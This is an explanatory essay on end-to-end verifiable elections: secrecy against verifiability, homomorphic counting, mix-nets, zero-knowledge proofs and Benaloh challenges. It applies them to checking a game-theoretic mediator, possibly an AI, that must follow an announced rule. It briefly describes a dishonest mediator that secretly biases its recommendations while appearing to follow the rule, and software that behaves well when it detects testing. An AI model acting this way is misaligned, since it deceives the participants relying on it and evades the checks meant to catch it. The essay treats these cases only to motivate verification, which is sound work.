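# End-to-end verifiable voting as a model for checking AI mediators

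## What do a verifiable election and a mediator have in common?

In an end-to-end verifiable election, voters can check their own recorded ballots and anyone can check the count, without trusting the equipment or the officials. Only a few such elections have taken place outside the laboratory. According to MIT Media Lab's *Crypto Voting + US Elections*, the city of Takoma Park, Maryland, held two, in 2009 and 2011, and the Australian state of Victoria adapted a different system for its 2014 parliamentary election.

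In game theory, a mediator collects private reports from several participants and gives each of them a private recommendation about what to do. It can be a person, a simple program or an AI system. Before it starts, it publishes the procedure it says it will use to turn reports into recommendations, called its announced rule. Participants face a problem similar to that of voters. They want to check that the mediator followed its rule without exposing what anyone reported or what advice anyone received.

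### Secrecy against checking

A show of hands is about the easiest vote to check, because everyone in the room can count and anyone the chair overlooks can protest on the spot. But it also lets everyone there, including a voter's employer or landlord, see how each person voted. A sealed machine that takes votes privately and prints a total keeps the votes secret, but nobody can tell whether the total is right. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) describes the same two extremes, using signed ballot papers and a black box as examples. It argues that cryptography lets an election be both secret and verifiable, without trading one off against the other.

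Paper elections already do a version of this. In 1856 the Australian colonies began to use identical ballot papers, which voters marked alone in a booth and dropped in a box. Until then each party could print its own papers, and their size and style revealed how a person had voted. The booth and the box keep the vote secret, while observers check that each voter puts in one paper and that nobody slips in extra ones. But observers can vouch only for what they see, and most voters see very little of the process themselves. Voters cast their votes, go home and hear the outcome from someone else, as Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2015) put it in *End-to-end verifiability*, a pamphlet for election officials.

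Keeler and Smyth take ballot secrecy to mean that nobody, including the election's organisers, learns a voter's vote. An election has individual verifiability if a voter can check that their own ballot is among the collected ballots, and universal verifiability if anyone can check that the announced result matches those ballots. An election needs both, because the universal check would still pass if someone secretly removed a thousand ballots and counted the rest correctly, and a voter who finds their own ballot in the collection still doesn't know whether the count is right.

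Even the two together miss one kind of fraud. A voter touches the name of one candidate, and the machine encrypts a vote for another. The ballot is there, the sum is right, and the vote is wrong. For this reason Benaloh and colleagues follow the vote along its whole path and ask for three checks:

- Cast as intended: the recorded ballot contains the choice the voter made.
- Recorded as cast: the ballot the voter cast appears unaltered on the public list.
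- Tallied as recorded: the announced result is the correct count of everything on that list.

They also show why verifiable elections use encryption, starting from the simplest design. An authority could publish every voter's name next to their vote. Anyone could check that election, but no vote would be secret. If the authority replaced the names with pseudonyms, voters could still find their own lines, but the authority could cheat by giving the same pseudonym to two people who are likely to vote alike. Each would find a line with the right pseudonym and the right vote without suspecting that they shared it, and the authority could fill the spare line as it liked. The third design publishes real names again, each beside an encrypted vote, so everyone can see who voted but not how. The authority must then count the votes without anyone reading them, and convince the public that the count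 is right.

### Four tools

The public list is called a bulletin board. The organisers can add entries to it, but nobody can secretly remove or change one. It also has to look the same to everyone. Otherwise, an authority could show one version to voters searching for their ballots and another to the people checking the count, and so pass both checks and still cheat. Keeler and Smyth point out that security definitions usually assume an honest board, so a real election has to ensure this by some other means.

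With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Encrypting a vote must also mix in fresh randomness, because otherwise a snoop could encrypt each candidate's name with the public key and look for matches on the board. Election designers often divide the private key among several trustees, for example so that any three of five can decrypt together but two corrupt trustees can't decrypt anything. Some encryption schemes also let officials add encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

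A commitment is a sealed value that its maker can open later but cannot change, like a prediction in an envelope that somebody else is holding. MIT Media Lab's account describes how a voting system called Prêt à Voter uses commitments. The order of the candidates differs from ballot to ballot, and the voter separates the list of names from the column of marks and casts only the marks. A stranger who has not seen the list cannot tell which candidate a cross in the third box is for. But if the authority could rewrite the list afterwards, it could count that cross for any candidate it liked. To prevent this, the authority commits to the order on every ballot before the election.

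The last tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Keeler and Smyth give the classic illustration. A woman has a red ball and a green ball, identical apart from colour, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, swaps the balls or leaves them, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this many times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers he has strong reason to believe her, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. In an election, such a proof can show that the count is correct without revealing how anyone voted.

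### Checking the result instead of the machine

Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and Wack, a specialist at the US standards institute NIST, rejected the simpler approach of inspecting voting software, certifying it and trusting it. Their paper (Rivest and Wack, 2006), written for the body that was drafting American voting-machine guidelines, proposed that a voting system should be software independent, meaning that a bug or alteration that nobody has noticed in its programs "cannot cause an undetectable change or error" in the result. This definition allows for bad software, even software that changes the result, as long as the change can be detected.

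In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) tests a voting system by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace every program in it. The system fails if that adversary could rig the election without fear of detection. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its own memory fails, because the adversary's program wrote the only record and a recount reads that same record again. A scanner that reads hand-marked paper passes, because voters mark the paper before any software touches it and people can count it by hand. Most cryptographic voting systems also pass, since voters and outsiders can catch a wrong ballot or a wrong sum with their own checks.

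The practical conclusion is Rivest's maxim, "Verify the election results, not the voting system". It rests on a fairly pessimistic view of how well software can be checked. Two transposed characters in the code can produce wrong totals at unpredictable times, and finding every such error in a large program is close to impossible. Certification can at best establish that a machine runs the approved program, which may itself contain errors. Trial runs are of limited help because a malicious program can behave well whenever it receives a signal that it is being tested.

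Software independence has limits, though. It makes a wrong result detectable but not necessarily correctable, so Rivest reserves the term "strongly software independent" for systems that can also correct the outcome without a new election. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) notes that the definition also leaves open which evidence people should trust in place of the software. A paper trail that has gaps or could have been tampered with cannot establish whether the result is right. Rivest also excludes one kind of misbehaviour. A screen that shows one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters may sway voters, but it does not violate the definition, because there is no correct outcome to compare with until the voter has chosen. This exclusion matters little for an election but would matter more for a mediator, whose whole purpose is to influence what people choose.

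Another difficulty is that people need software to check the proofs. Benaloh and colleagues answer that anyone may write a checking program, that voters may pick one from a newspaper, party or campaign group they trust, and that a single checker who finds a specific, confirmable error is enough to overturn a tally. They do not count a system as end-to-end verifiable without this freedom of choice. Gat (2026), in *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, objects that the ordinary voter has merely exchanged one black box for another, and cites a 2009 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required that citizens be able to check the essential steps of an election "without special expert knowledge". A free choice of checkers does not meet that standard, but it does remove the need for everyone to trust the same program, which was Rivest and Wack's concern.

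### A mediator in the game of Chicken

Secrecy serves another purpose for a mediator, which the two-player game Chicken illustrates. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can give way (C, for "chicken") or drive on (D, for "dare"). The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second driver plays C | Second driver plays D |
|---|---|---|
| First driver plays C | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
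| First driver plays D | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both drivers would do well at (C, C), but they cannot simply agree on it, because each could then gain a point by driving on. Left to themselves, they have three Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither driver gains by changing strategy alone. In two of them, one driver drives on and the other gives way, for payoffs of 7 and 2 respectively. In the third, each gives way with probability two thirds and expects a payoff of about 4.67, which is lowered by the occasional crash.

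*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) shows that advice can improve on all this. Suppose a mediator picks one of the pairs (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C) with equal probability and tells each driver only their own move. If both obey, each receives 6, 2 or 7 equally often, an average of 5, and they never crash.

Each driver does better by obeying the mediator, provided that the other driver obeys too. A driver who hears D knows that the other has heard C, because the mediator never tells both drivers D. Obeying then yields 7, while giving way yields 6. For a driver who hears C, the other is equally likely to have heard C or D. Obeying therefore yields 6 or 2, an average of 4, while daring yields 7 or 0, an average of 3.5.

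Aumann's name for such an arrangement is a correlated equilibrium: a distribution over joint recommendations that each participant does best to follow, knowing only their own, if the others follow theirs. Written out, the condition is that for every action *a* the mediator may recommend to a player, and every alternative *b*,

Σ p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where *s* runs over the advice the other player may have received, *p* is the probability of each pair and *u* is the player's payoff. For a driver who hears C and thinks of daring, the sum is ⅓ × (6 − 7) + ⅓ × (2 − 0) = ⅓, so the condition holds with a little to spare.

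If both drivers can see the whole pair, each has a reason to disobey when it is (C, C), because each knows the other is about to give way and switching to D would raise their own payoff from 6 to 7. The mediator can then no longer use the pair that made the advice valuable. The drivers would still follow (C, D) and (D, C), but a mediator who alternates between those two can offer each driver only 4.5 on average. An ordinary mediator therefore has to keep each player's advice from the other. Ballot secrecy protects voters from other people, while the mediator's secrecy also gives each driver a reason to obey.

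There are ways round this, with drawbacks. *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, by Hubáček and Yeo, describes a protocol in which a program on a blockchain announces the whole pair publicly. Each player must first pay a deposit, and gets it back only if the other player confirms afterwards. For this version of Chicken, their formula sets the deposit at 6 points, while a player would gain 1 point by breaking (C, C). The method works only for outcomes where no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Lehrer and Sorin, in *One Shot Public Mediated Talk*, keep the announcement public by having the players send private messages first. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, replace the mediator with a protocol that the players run between themselves.

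In Chicken, the mediator has nothing to ask the drivers because everyone knows the payoffs. If each driver privately knew how badly a crash would hurt them, the mediator would have to ask before it could advise. Forges and Ray's (2024) survey of the field, *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, describes this larger arrangement as a communication equilibrium. Participants first report what they privately know, then the mediator recommends an action to each. The mediator's rule must make it worthwhile for them both to report truthfully and to obey.

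The survey also covers experiments on whether people follow such advice. In one by Duffy and Feltovich, subjects playing the game of Chicken followed about 75% of recommendations when the mediator's distribution was a correlated equilibrium, and 53% when it was not. So people respond to the quality of the rule, though imperfectly, and they can do so only if they know which rule the mediator is using.

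A dishonest mediator can exploit this. Suppose it announces the fair three-way draw but always picks (D, C) to please the first driver. The second driver hears C, as they would two times in three under the announced rule, expects 4 on average, obeys, and receives 2. The rule permits this outcome. A crash on the mediator's advice would have exposed it at once, because (D, D) is not among the permitted pairs, but a biased choice among permitted pairs looks like bad luck. A single round gives the second driver no evidence of cheating. Over ten rounds they could grow suspicious, since an honest mediator would draw (D, C) ten times running only about once in 59,000 attempts.

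### Where the two match, and where they part

The roles in the two settings line up as follows.

| In an election | With a mediator |
|---|---|
| Voter | Participant |
| Ballot | Private report |
| Count | Announced rule |
| Officials and their machines | Mediator |
| One published result | A separate private recommendation for each participant |

The first four rows carry over fairly well. A participant, like a voter, wants to know that the mediator recorded the report correctly and did not drop or alter it afterwards. Everyone wants to know that the mediator's output follows from its inputs. Rivest and Wack's question also applies to a mediator. If someone secretly replaced its software, could the new software favour one side and leave no trace? The mediator that always picks (D, C) plainly could do so in a single round with no further checks.

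The count and the announced rule match less closely than the table suggests, because a count has one right answer, while the rule in Chicken has three permitted answers and a set of odds, and the odds are the part that matters. Rivest accepts election software that breaks ties in varying ways, so long as each outcome is legally acceptable. The biased mediator would pass by that standard, because (D, C) is acceptable every time, so a check on a mediator has to cover the random draw itself.

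The main difference, shown in the last row, is that an election publishes one result, while a mediator gives each participant a different secret one. A false election total is false for everybody, so one competent checker anywhere can expose it. A participant in mediation knows only their own report and recommendation, and can't tell from these whether the recommendation was right, because that also depends on other people's reports and on the draw. An outsider knows even less. Any public evidence therefore has to prove that the announced rule connects the sealed reports going in to the sealed recommendations coming out.

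Verifying a mediator also requires checking that each person received the right recommendation. Elections don't need this step because all voters read the same published result. A mediator could compute every recommendation correctly, post sealed copies for everyone to check, and then privately send one of the drivers a different recommendation.

Keeping advice secret can be easier for a mediator than keeping votes secret is for an election, because votes must stay secret permanently, while the advice in a single game of Chicken must stay secret only until both drivers have moved. The mediator could then reveal the advice without weakening either driver's reason to follow it. However, any private reports used to produce the advice may be as sensitive as a ballot.

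## How can anyone check a count of encrypted votes?

Election designers have two main ways to count the encrypted ballots on the bulletin board without revealing how anyone voted. In homomorphic counting, officials add up the encrypted ballots and decrypt only the total. In a mix-net, a chain of servers shuffles and re-encrypts the ballots so that nobody can trace one to its voter, and officials then decrypt them one by one. Both methods need proofs that the people running them did not cheat.

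### Adding up sealed votes

Homomorphic counting often uses a variant of the ElGamal encryption scheme, which Keeler and Smyth explain with numbers small enough to check by hand. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. The key holder chooses a private key, x = 6, and raises a fixed public number, g = 5, to that power. The result, y = 5^6 = 8, is published as the public key.

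With numbers this small, anyone could find the private key by trying each power of 5 in turn. Real elections use primes hundreds of digits long, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find the private key from the public key in a practical amount of time. Keeler and Smyth point out that a large quantum computer could.

To encrypt a vote m, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the voter's computer picks a random number r and posts a pair of numbers:

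c₁ = g^r and c₂ = g^m × y^r.

The factor y^r hides the vote. The key holder can compute this factor without knowing r, because c₁^x equals y^r. Dividing c₂ by y^r leaves g^m. Suppose three people vote 1, 0 and 1, with random numbers 3, 5 and 2.

| Vote m | Random number r | c₁ = 5^r | c₂ = 5^m × 8^r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| Product of each column | | 9 | 6 |

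The two yes votes look different once encrypted, so an eavesdropper cannot match them. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the bottom row is an encryption of the sum of the votes. The key holder computes 9^6 = 3, divides 6 by 3 to get 2, and recognises 2 as 5^2, so the total is two yes votes. Anyone can repeat the multiplication from the public list, and the key holder has used the private key only once, on the total.

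### Proving the total

Nobody else can do that last step, so a dishonest key holder could announce a total of 3 without fear of contradiction. The key holder therefore has to prove that the total is right while keeping the key secret. If the total is 2, the hidden factor must have been 6 ÷ 2 = 3. That is correct only if the same private key turns 5 into 8 and also turns 9 into 3. Adida, in *Helios*, the paper that introduced a web voting system of that name, uses a protocol by Chaum and Pedersen to prove that two powers share an exponent in this way:

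1. The key holder picks a random number w and publishes A = g^w and B = c₁^w.
2. The key holder receives a random challenge, e.
3. The key holder answers with t = w + e × x.
4. Anyone can check that g^t = A × y^e and that c₁^t = B × (c₂ ÷ g^m)^e.

With w = 7 and a challenge of 2, A is 17, B is 4 and the answer is 19. Both sides of the first equation equal 7, and both sides of the second equal 13. If the key holder had claimed a total of 3, the sides of the second equation would have been 13 and 18, which don't match. The random w keeps the answer from revealing the private key. A dishonest key holder can prepare an A and B that work for one particular challenge, but a real election has far too many possible challenges to guess the right one.

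Somebody has to choose the challenge, and the public has no reason to trust anyone the officials appoint. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic replaces the challenger with a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that nobody can predict or control. The key holder feeds A and B into the function and uses the output as the challenge, so changing A or B afterwards would change the challenge too. Anyone can then check the finished proof on the bulletin board at any time, provided that the hash also covers the claim itself. Smyth's *Verifiability of Helios Mixnet* found that some implementations left the claim out of the hash.

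### Keeping ballots honest

Encryption can hide an invalid vote as well as a valid one. A voter could encrypt 5 instead of 1 and cast five votes, or encrypt −1 and take a vote away from a candidate. Officials never decrypt individual ballots, so they would see only a slightly wrong total. Each ballot must therefore carry a proof that it contains either 0 or 1, and the proof must not reveal which.

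The proof adapts the Chaum–Pedersen protocol. If the vote is 0, the same exponent r turns g into c₁ and y into c₂. If the vote is 1, r turns g into c₁ and y into c₂/g. The voter's computer has to show that one of these statements is true. Anyone who knows the challenge in advance can fake the protocol by choosing the answer t first and working backwards to a suitable A and B. So the computer picks its own challenge for the false statement and fakes that half. The two challenges must add up to the output of the hash function, so the computer cannot also choose the challenge for the true statement and has to answer it honestly. Both halves pass, and a checker cannot tell which one is fake.

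*Electing a University President using Open-Audit Voting*, by Adida, de Marneffe and colleagues, describes how the second version of Helios combines such proofs. A ballot contains a separate encrypted number for each candidate, with a proof that the number is 0 or 1. Another proof shows that the sum of these numbers is within the allowed limit, because otherwise a voter entitled to one choice could vote for every candidate.

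### Splitting the key

To stop any one person from secretly decrypting individual ballots, each trustee can create part of the private key. In the example, suppose one trustee has the private key 2 and another has 4. They publish 5^2 = 2 and 5^4 = 4 (modulo 23), whose product, 8, is the public key from before. Neither trustee learns that the combined private key is 6. To decrypt the total, each trustee raises 9 to their own private key, which gives 12 and 6, and publishes the result with a Chaum–Pedersen proof. The product of 12 and 6 is 3 modulo 23, which is the factor that has to be removed.

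In this simple scheme, the count cannot go ahead if one trustee is missing or has lost a key. A threshold scheme avoids the problem by making the private key a point on a hidden curve. If any three of five trustees should be enough, the curve is a parabola, and each trustee knows one other point on it. Three points determine a parabola, while two reveal nothing about the key. Benaloh (2006), in *Simple Verifiable Elections*, suggests thresholds such as 3 of 5, 8 of 10 or 90 of 100. A low threshold makes it easier for a few trustees to conspire to break ballot secrecy, and a high one lets a few discontented trustees block the result. He notes that even if all the trustees conspired, they could not falsify the count.

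The Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium used Helios to elect its president in March 2009. Adida and colleagues chose the simple scheme because the threshold scheme was harder to implement securely, and they had a notary keep backups of the keys. Most of the trustees were not computer scientists, so outside experts inspected the program that generated the keys. The organisers then ran it on laptops without hard disks or working wireless cards, saved the keys to USB sticks and destroyed the CDs used to start the laptops. The trustees still had to trust the experts a good deal. Anyone can recheck the count later, but if somebody copies a key while it is being made, no later check will undo that.

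### Shuffling ballots

Adding up votes doesn't help with ballots that have a write-in name or ranked candidates. Officials have to read these ballots in full, without anyone knowing who cast them.

*Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981) introduced the mix-net to hide who e-mails whom, and suggested elections as another use. With three servers, a voter encrypts the ballot for the third server, then encrypts the result for the second, and then for the first, like a letter inside three envelopes. Each server removes one layer from every ballot, sorts the contents to hide the order in which they arrived, and passes them on. If at least one server keeps its shuffle secret, nobody can follow a ballot through all three.

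Chaum's design guards against two ways of tracing ballots. Each layer contains fresh randomness, without which an observer could match a server's outputs to its inputs. The servers also discard duplicates, because otherwise a snoop could submit a copy of Alice's sealed ballot and identify her vote as the one that appeared twice at the end. *Making Mix Nets Robust For Electronic Voting By Randomized Partial Checking* (Jakobsson, Juels and Rivest, 2002) gives the example of a voter suspected of writing in "Julius Caesar". With some encryption schemes, the snoop can disguise the copy by re-encrypting it, so voters also have to prove that they know what their own ballot contains.

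The layered design has practical weaknesses. Only the server with the right key can remove each layer, so a server that drops out holds up the whole election. In Chaum's elections, voters sign their ballots under pseudonyms from a public roster, which prevents a server from forging votes. But a server can still discard a ballot, and only the voter who cast it has the receipt that would prove it.

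In *SoK*, a survey of mix-nets, Haines and Müller credit Park and colleagues with a different approach. Each voter encrypts their ballot once, under the trustees' shared public key. Each server in turn then changes how the ballots look by multiplying each one by a fresh encryption of 0. In the example, (4, 2) is an encryption of 0 with random number 4. Multiplying the ballot (10, 7) by it gives (17, 14), which still decrypts to a vote of 1. The server shuffles the new pairs and posts them. After the last server finishes, the trustees decrypt the list.

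Anyone can act as a server, because re-encrypting requires no secret key. Benaloh proposes inviting all interested parties to shuffle in turn. If a party fails to prove that its shuffle was correct, the officials discard that shuffle and pass the previous list to the next party. Haenni, Locher and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Code Algorithms for Verifiable Re-Encryption Mix-Nets*, call re-encryption mix-nets the dominant approach of recent years. Haines and Müller report that Norway, Estonia, Switzerland and Australia have used mix-nets in political elections.

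### Checking half of a shuffle

A dishonest server could replace Alice's ballot with an encrypted vote of its own, and the list it posted would look no different. It could prove its innocence by publishing the complete shuffle, but that would reveal the very thing it is supposed to hide. Jakobsson and colleagues proposed a compromise called randomized partial checking, in which each server reveals about half of its shuffle:

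1. The servers work in pairs. Each posts its shuffled list, along with a commitment to where every ballot came from or went.
2. When all have finished, they jointly generate a random number and hash it together with the contents of the bulletin board.
3. For each ballot on the list between two paired servers, the hash decides which of them has to open its link. Either the first server shows where the ballot came from, or the second shows where it went, but never both.
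4. Anyone can check that the two ends of each opened link are encryptions of the same vote.

A server that replaces a ballot has at least a one-in-two chance of having to open the false link. The probability of replacing k ballots unnoticed is therefore at most 1/2^k. Whether that is low enough depends on the margin of victory. If one party wins a small election by 54 votes to 46, a cheat might have decided it by changing four ballots, with a 1 in 16 chance of escaping detection. In the American presidential election of 2000, a cheat would have had to change at least 480 votes in Florida, with a 1/2^480 chance of escaping detection. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest calculating this probability after each count and, if the probability is too high, repeating the shuffle with a stronger proof.

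The method weakens secrecy. The opened links show which half of the final ballots contains Alice's, so among 1,000 ballots a guess is right one time in 500 instead of one in 1,000. Most of the servers also have to be honest, so that at least one pair contains no cheat, whereas Chaum's method needed only one honest server. In a large electorate, hiding among half the ballots is probably enough, but with two participants, as in the game of Chicken, opening half the links could reveal exactly who reported what. The guarantees also depend on careful implementation. In *Randomized Partial Checking Revisited*, Khazaei and Wikström broke both correctness and secrecy in the method as first described. In *Information Leakage in Mix Networks with Randomized Partial Checking*, Bloom and Popoveniuc (2009) found that a shuffle made from weak random numbers can be revealed entirely.

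### Proving the whole shuffle

Benaloh describes a proof that reveals no links between the ballots going into the server and those coming out. Besides its real output, the server posts about 100 extra shuffles of the same input. It hashes them all to get one bit for each shuffle. If the bit is 0, the server reveals how it made that shuffle from the input, and if the bit is 1, it reveals how to turn that shuffle into the real output.

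If the server has replaced a ballot, the input and the real output contain different votes, and no extra list can match both. To pass the check, the server must therefore guess every bit correctly before it makes the lists, and the probability of that is 1/2^100. An honest server doesn't reveal which ballot became which vote, because for each list it shows only one half of the path from input to output.

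This many lists are necessary because a cheating server can retry in private. With only 20, it could make a batch, hash it, and discard it if the bits were wrong, repeating until it succeeded after about a million attempts on average. The original Helios used 80 extra lists, and Zeus, a later system derived from it, uses 128 (Li 2016, *helios server mixnet*).

Each extra list is as long as the ballot list, so the proof becomes very large. Newer proofs replace the repetition with algebra. Neff's *A Verifiable Secret Shuffle and its Application to E-Voting* describes one whose size does not grow when people demand a smaller chance of undetected cheating. Haenni and colleagues explain another, by Wikström and Terelius, which works roughly as follows.

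The server first commits to its shuffle, and a hash then assigns a random weight to each input ballot. Anyone can raise each input to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The server does the same with the outputs, giving each output the weight of the input it came from. If the server only shuffled and re-encrypted the ballots, both products encrypt the same value. If it changed a ballot, the two values will almost certainly differ, because the server had to post its output before it knew the weights.

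The server cannot publish the weights of the outputs, since these would reveal the shuffle. Instead, it gives a zero-knowledge proof that it used the original weights in the order to which it committed. It also has to show that this order is a genuine shuffle, which uses each ballot exactly once. For this, it treats the shuffle as a table of numbers b with one row for each output and one column for each input. A genuine shuffle has a single 1 in every row and column, and zeros elsewhere. The numbers in each row must add up to 1, and for weights x₁ to x_N the table must satisfy

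∏ᵢ Σⱼ bᵢⱼ xⱼ = ∏ⱼ xⱼ.

If a server with two ballots copies the first and drops the second, the left side is x₁ × x₁ while the right side is x₁ × x₂. The test then fails for almost any choice of weights.

Haines and Müller call such proofs "perfect" because they almost certainly reveal a change to even one ballot, and they call partial checking "relaxed". But Haenni and colleagues consider perfect proofs almost impossible for a non-specialist to program correctly, and Haines, Gore and Sharma (2020) argue that computers should check both the mathematics and the program.

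### One ballot through Helios

Helios, first released in 2008, has used both counting methods. In the original version, a voter receives an e-mail with a link and a password. The link opens a page that loads the questions and the public key, then doesn't contact the server again until she is ready to cast her vote, so she can disconnect from the internet while she fills in her ballot.

Alice's browser encrypts her ballot and shows a confirmation code, which is a hash of the encrypted vote. She can then have the browser open this ballot as a test and encrypt a new one, or she can cast it. If she casts it, the browser deletes her choice and the random numbers used to encrypt it, and only then asks for her password. The server records the encrypted vote, e-mails her the code and posts the ballot next to her name, where she can look it up.

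After the election closes, the server shuffles all the ballots and uses its 80 extra lists to prove that it shuffled them correctly. It then decrypts each ballot, with a proof that the decryption is correct, and counts the votes. Afterward, it deletes the private key and the details of the shuffle. Adida kept this version simple by making the server its only trustee. Alice has to trust the server to keep her vote secret, but not to count correctly.

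From the second version on, her ballot is a row of encrypted zeros and ones with their proofs. After she casts it, the software checks the proofs, multiplies all the ballots together, candidate by candidate, and gives the results to several trustees, who decrypt only the totals. Adida and colleagues switched to this method, called homomorphic counting, partly because it is easier to program efficiently, and so makes it easier for outsiders to write their own checking programs.

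The other reason was Louvain's electoral system. Votes carried different weights depending on whether they came from faculty, staff, researchers or students, but the rules forbade revealing any single group's result. With a mix-net, the officials would have had to decrypt each group's ballots separately to apply the weights. With homomorphic counting, they could weight a vote while it was still encrypted, by raising its encryption to the power of the weight.

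Even so, the final totals would have revealed how each group voted. If a professor's vote counted for 1,000 and a student's for 1, a total of 3,012 would mean three professors and twelve students. With the far larger weights that Louvain's formula produced, almost every total could have come from only one combination of votes. The organisers therefore rounded the weights so that about 100,000 combinations fitted each candidate's total, while keeping the error below one ten-thousandth. Encryption cannot hide what the published result reveals, and a mediator has the same problem if its advice lets a participant work out what somebody else reported.

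### Which rules each method can handle

Homomorphic counting suits any election whose result is a sum. Voters can choose one candidate, approve several or cast weighted votes. The method can't handle write-in names, because the ballot has no encrypted number for an unlisted candidate. It also struggles with systems that eliminate the weakest candidate and transfer that candidate's votes to each voter's next choice, since the totals don't show which choices came from the same ballot. Fully homomorphic encryption would allow any calculation on encrypted ballots, but Keeler and Smyth consider it too slow for practical elections.

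A mix-net can handle all of these rules because it gives officials a list of complete, readable ballots. Haines and colleagues say that almost every voting scheme with a non-trivial way of counting relies on shuffle proofs. But a complete ballot can identify its voter. Ten candidates can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so an unusual order may well be unique. Helios reduces this risk by treating every question as a separate election with its own shuffle, but nobody can split up a ranking that way and still count it.

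A mediator must also send advice back to the person who made each report, but a mix-net is designed to break the link between a report and its sender. Chaum's paper describes a way to reply anyway. The sender encloses an untraceable return address, which lets the recipient reply through the same servers without learning who the sender is.

### What a checker has to do

To check a homomorphic count, an outsider downloads the public key, every encrypted ballot with its proofs, the trustees' contributions and the announced totals. A program then checks the proofs on each ballot, multiplies the encrypted ballots together and checks that the trustees decrypted the product correctly. For a mix-net, the outsider also needs the list that each server posted, the proof of each shuffle and a decryption proof for every ballot. The program checks these and then counts the decrypted ballots.

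Homomorphic counts seem to be quicker to check than mix-nets, though much of the measured gap in computing time came from the programming. Adida's complete audit of a mix-net election with 500 voters and two questions took four hours on a laptop, or about four answers a minute. The program for Louvain's homomorphic count processed 1,300 ballots a minute, so the roughly 4,000 ballots in each round would have taken about three minutes. But that program was written in C, a fast language, and Adida's in Python, a slow one. A second Louvain checker, written in Python by an independent company, processed only around 13 ballots a minute, 100 times fewer.

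The company's program confirmed the result, which mattered because the leading candidate had missed an outright majority in the first round by fewer than two weighted votes. But Louvain's rules kept secret who had voted, so the bulletin board listed aliases, and outsiders had to rely on the election commission to confirm that each alias belonged to a real voter. Even a perfect check of the count also cannot show that the ballots were cast as intended.

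## How can a voter know that the machine recorded the right vote?

If Alice touches "yes" and her computer encrypts "no", every proof about the count will still pass. She needs the computer because the numbers in a real election are far too long to multiply by hand, and she can't tell whether the encrypted vote is right by looking at it. In the earlier example with the public key 8, a yes vote encrypted with the random number 3 is (10, 7), and a no vote encrypted with the same number is (10, 6).

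The computer could tell Alice which random number it used, and she could then repeat the encryption on another machine and compare the results. But anyone she gave the number to could do the same, so she could prove to an employer or a vote buyer how she voted. She needs a check that convinces her without letting her prove her vote to anyone else.

### Cast it or open it

The usual solution is a challenge audit, which tests the device on ballots that will not count. Benaloh proposed it in 2006, and election researchers often call it the Benaloh challenge. As Jamroga (2023) explains in *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge*, it works like this:

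1. The voter fills in a blank ballot on the device.
2. The device encrypts the ballot and hands over the encrypted vote, which commits it to that vote.
3. The voter then decides whether to cast the encrypted vote or open it.
4. If the voter opens it, the device reveals the random number, and anyone can check what the ballot contains. The officials discard that ballot and the voter starts again with a new one.

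Suppose Alice wants to vote yes, but her device has produced (10, 6), an encrypted no. If she opens the ballot to test it, the device has to reveal a random number that encrypts a yes as (10, 6). No such number exists, because in this small example only 3 puts a 10 in first place, and a yes encrypted with 3 is (10, 7). If the device had received her decision to test or cast the ballot before encrypting the vote, it could have encrypted a yes whenever she was going to test it and a no whenever she was going to cast it.

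An opened ballot cannot count, because Alice now holds the random number and could use it as a receipt. So nobody checks the ballot that is actually counted. Alice trusts it only because the device had no way to predict, when it made the ballot, whether she would open it. She also needs a second device to check an opened ballot, since a rigged laptop can display "all correct" whatever the ballot contains. In Helios, she would enter the confirmation code and the revealed data into a checking program on another computer.

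### The odds of escaping

One challenge tells Alice fairly little about her own vote, but a few voters who challenge can protect everyone else. Suppose voters open a share q of all ballots, and the devices cannot tell which. An altered ballot escapes if its voter casts it, which has probability 1 − q. Two altered ballots both escape with probability (1 − q) × (1 − q), and k of them all escape with probability

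(1 − q)^k.

If voters open 2% of ballots and the devices alter 150, the chance that nobody opens an altered one is 0.98^150, or about 5%. If voters open only 0.5%, the chance is about 47%.

The size of the electorate does not appear in the formula, so 150 altered ballots are as likely to escape detection among two thousand as among ten million. Large elections are therefore easier to protect, as long as the lead is large too. Switching 150 votes is enough to overturn a lead of 298, but overturning a lead of 20,000 would take more than 10,000 switches. Even if voters opened only one ballot in a thousand, the chance of that many switches going undetected would be less than 1 in 20,000.

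These figures are optimistic in one respect, because a voter who opens a ballot adds nothing to q if they don't check it properly or if they blame an error on their own typing. Trials suggest that few voters complete the check.

### When the device can guess

The formula also assumes that challenges are unpredictable. If all the voters who challenge are under thirty, and the devices can estimate a voter's age, a cheat will alter only older people's ballots. For those ballots q is zero, so the cheat is certain to escape detection. The cheat also escapes if the instructions tell everyone to open one ballot and cast the next, because a rigged device can then encrypt the first ballot honestly and alter the second.

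A voter's own phone or laptop is especially well placed to guess which ballots are tests. It may hold enough of her reading and messages to predict her vote, so a ballot for a party she detests is probably a test. But opening a ballot reveals the choice in it, so a voter who wants to keep her real choice private has good reason to test with a false one.

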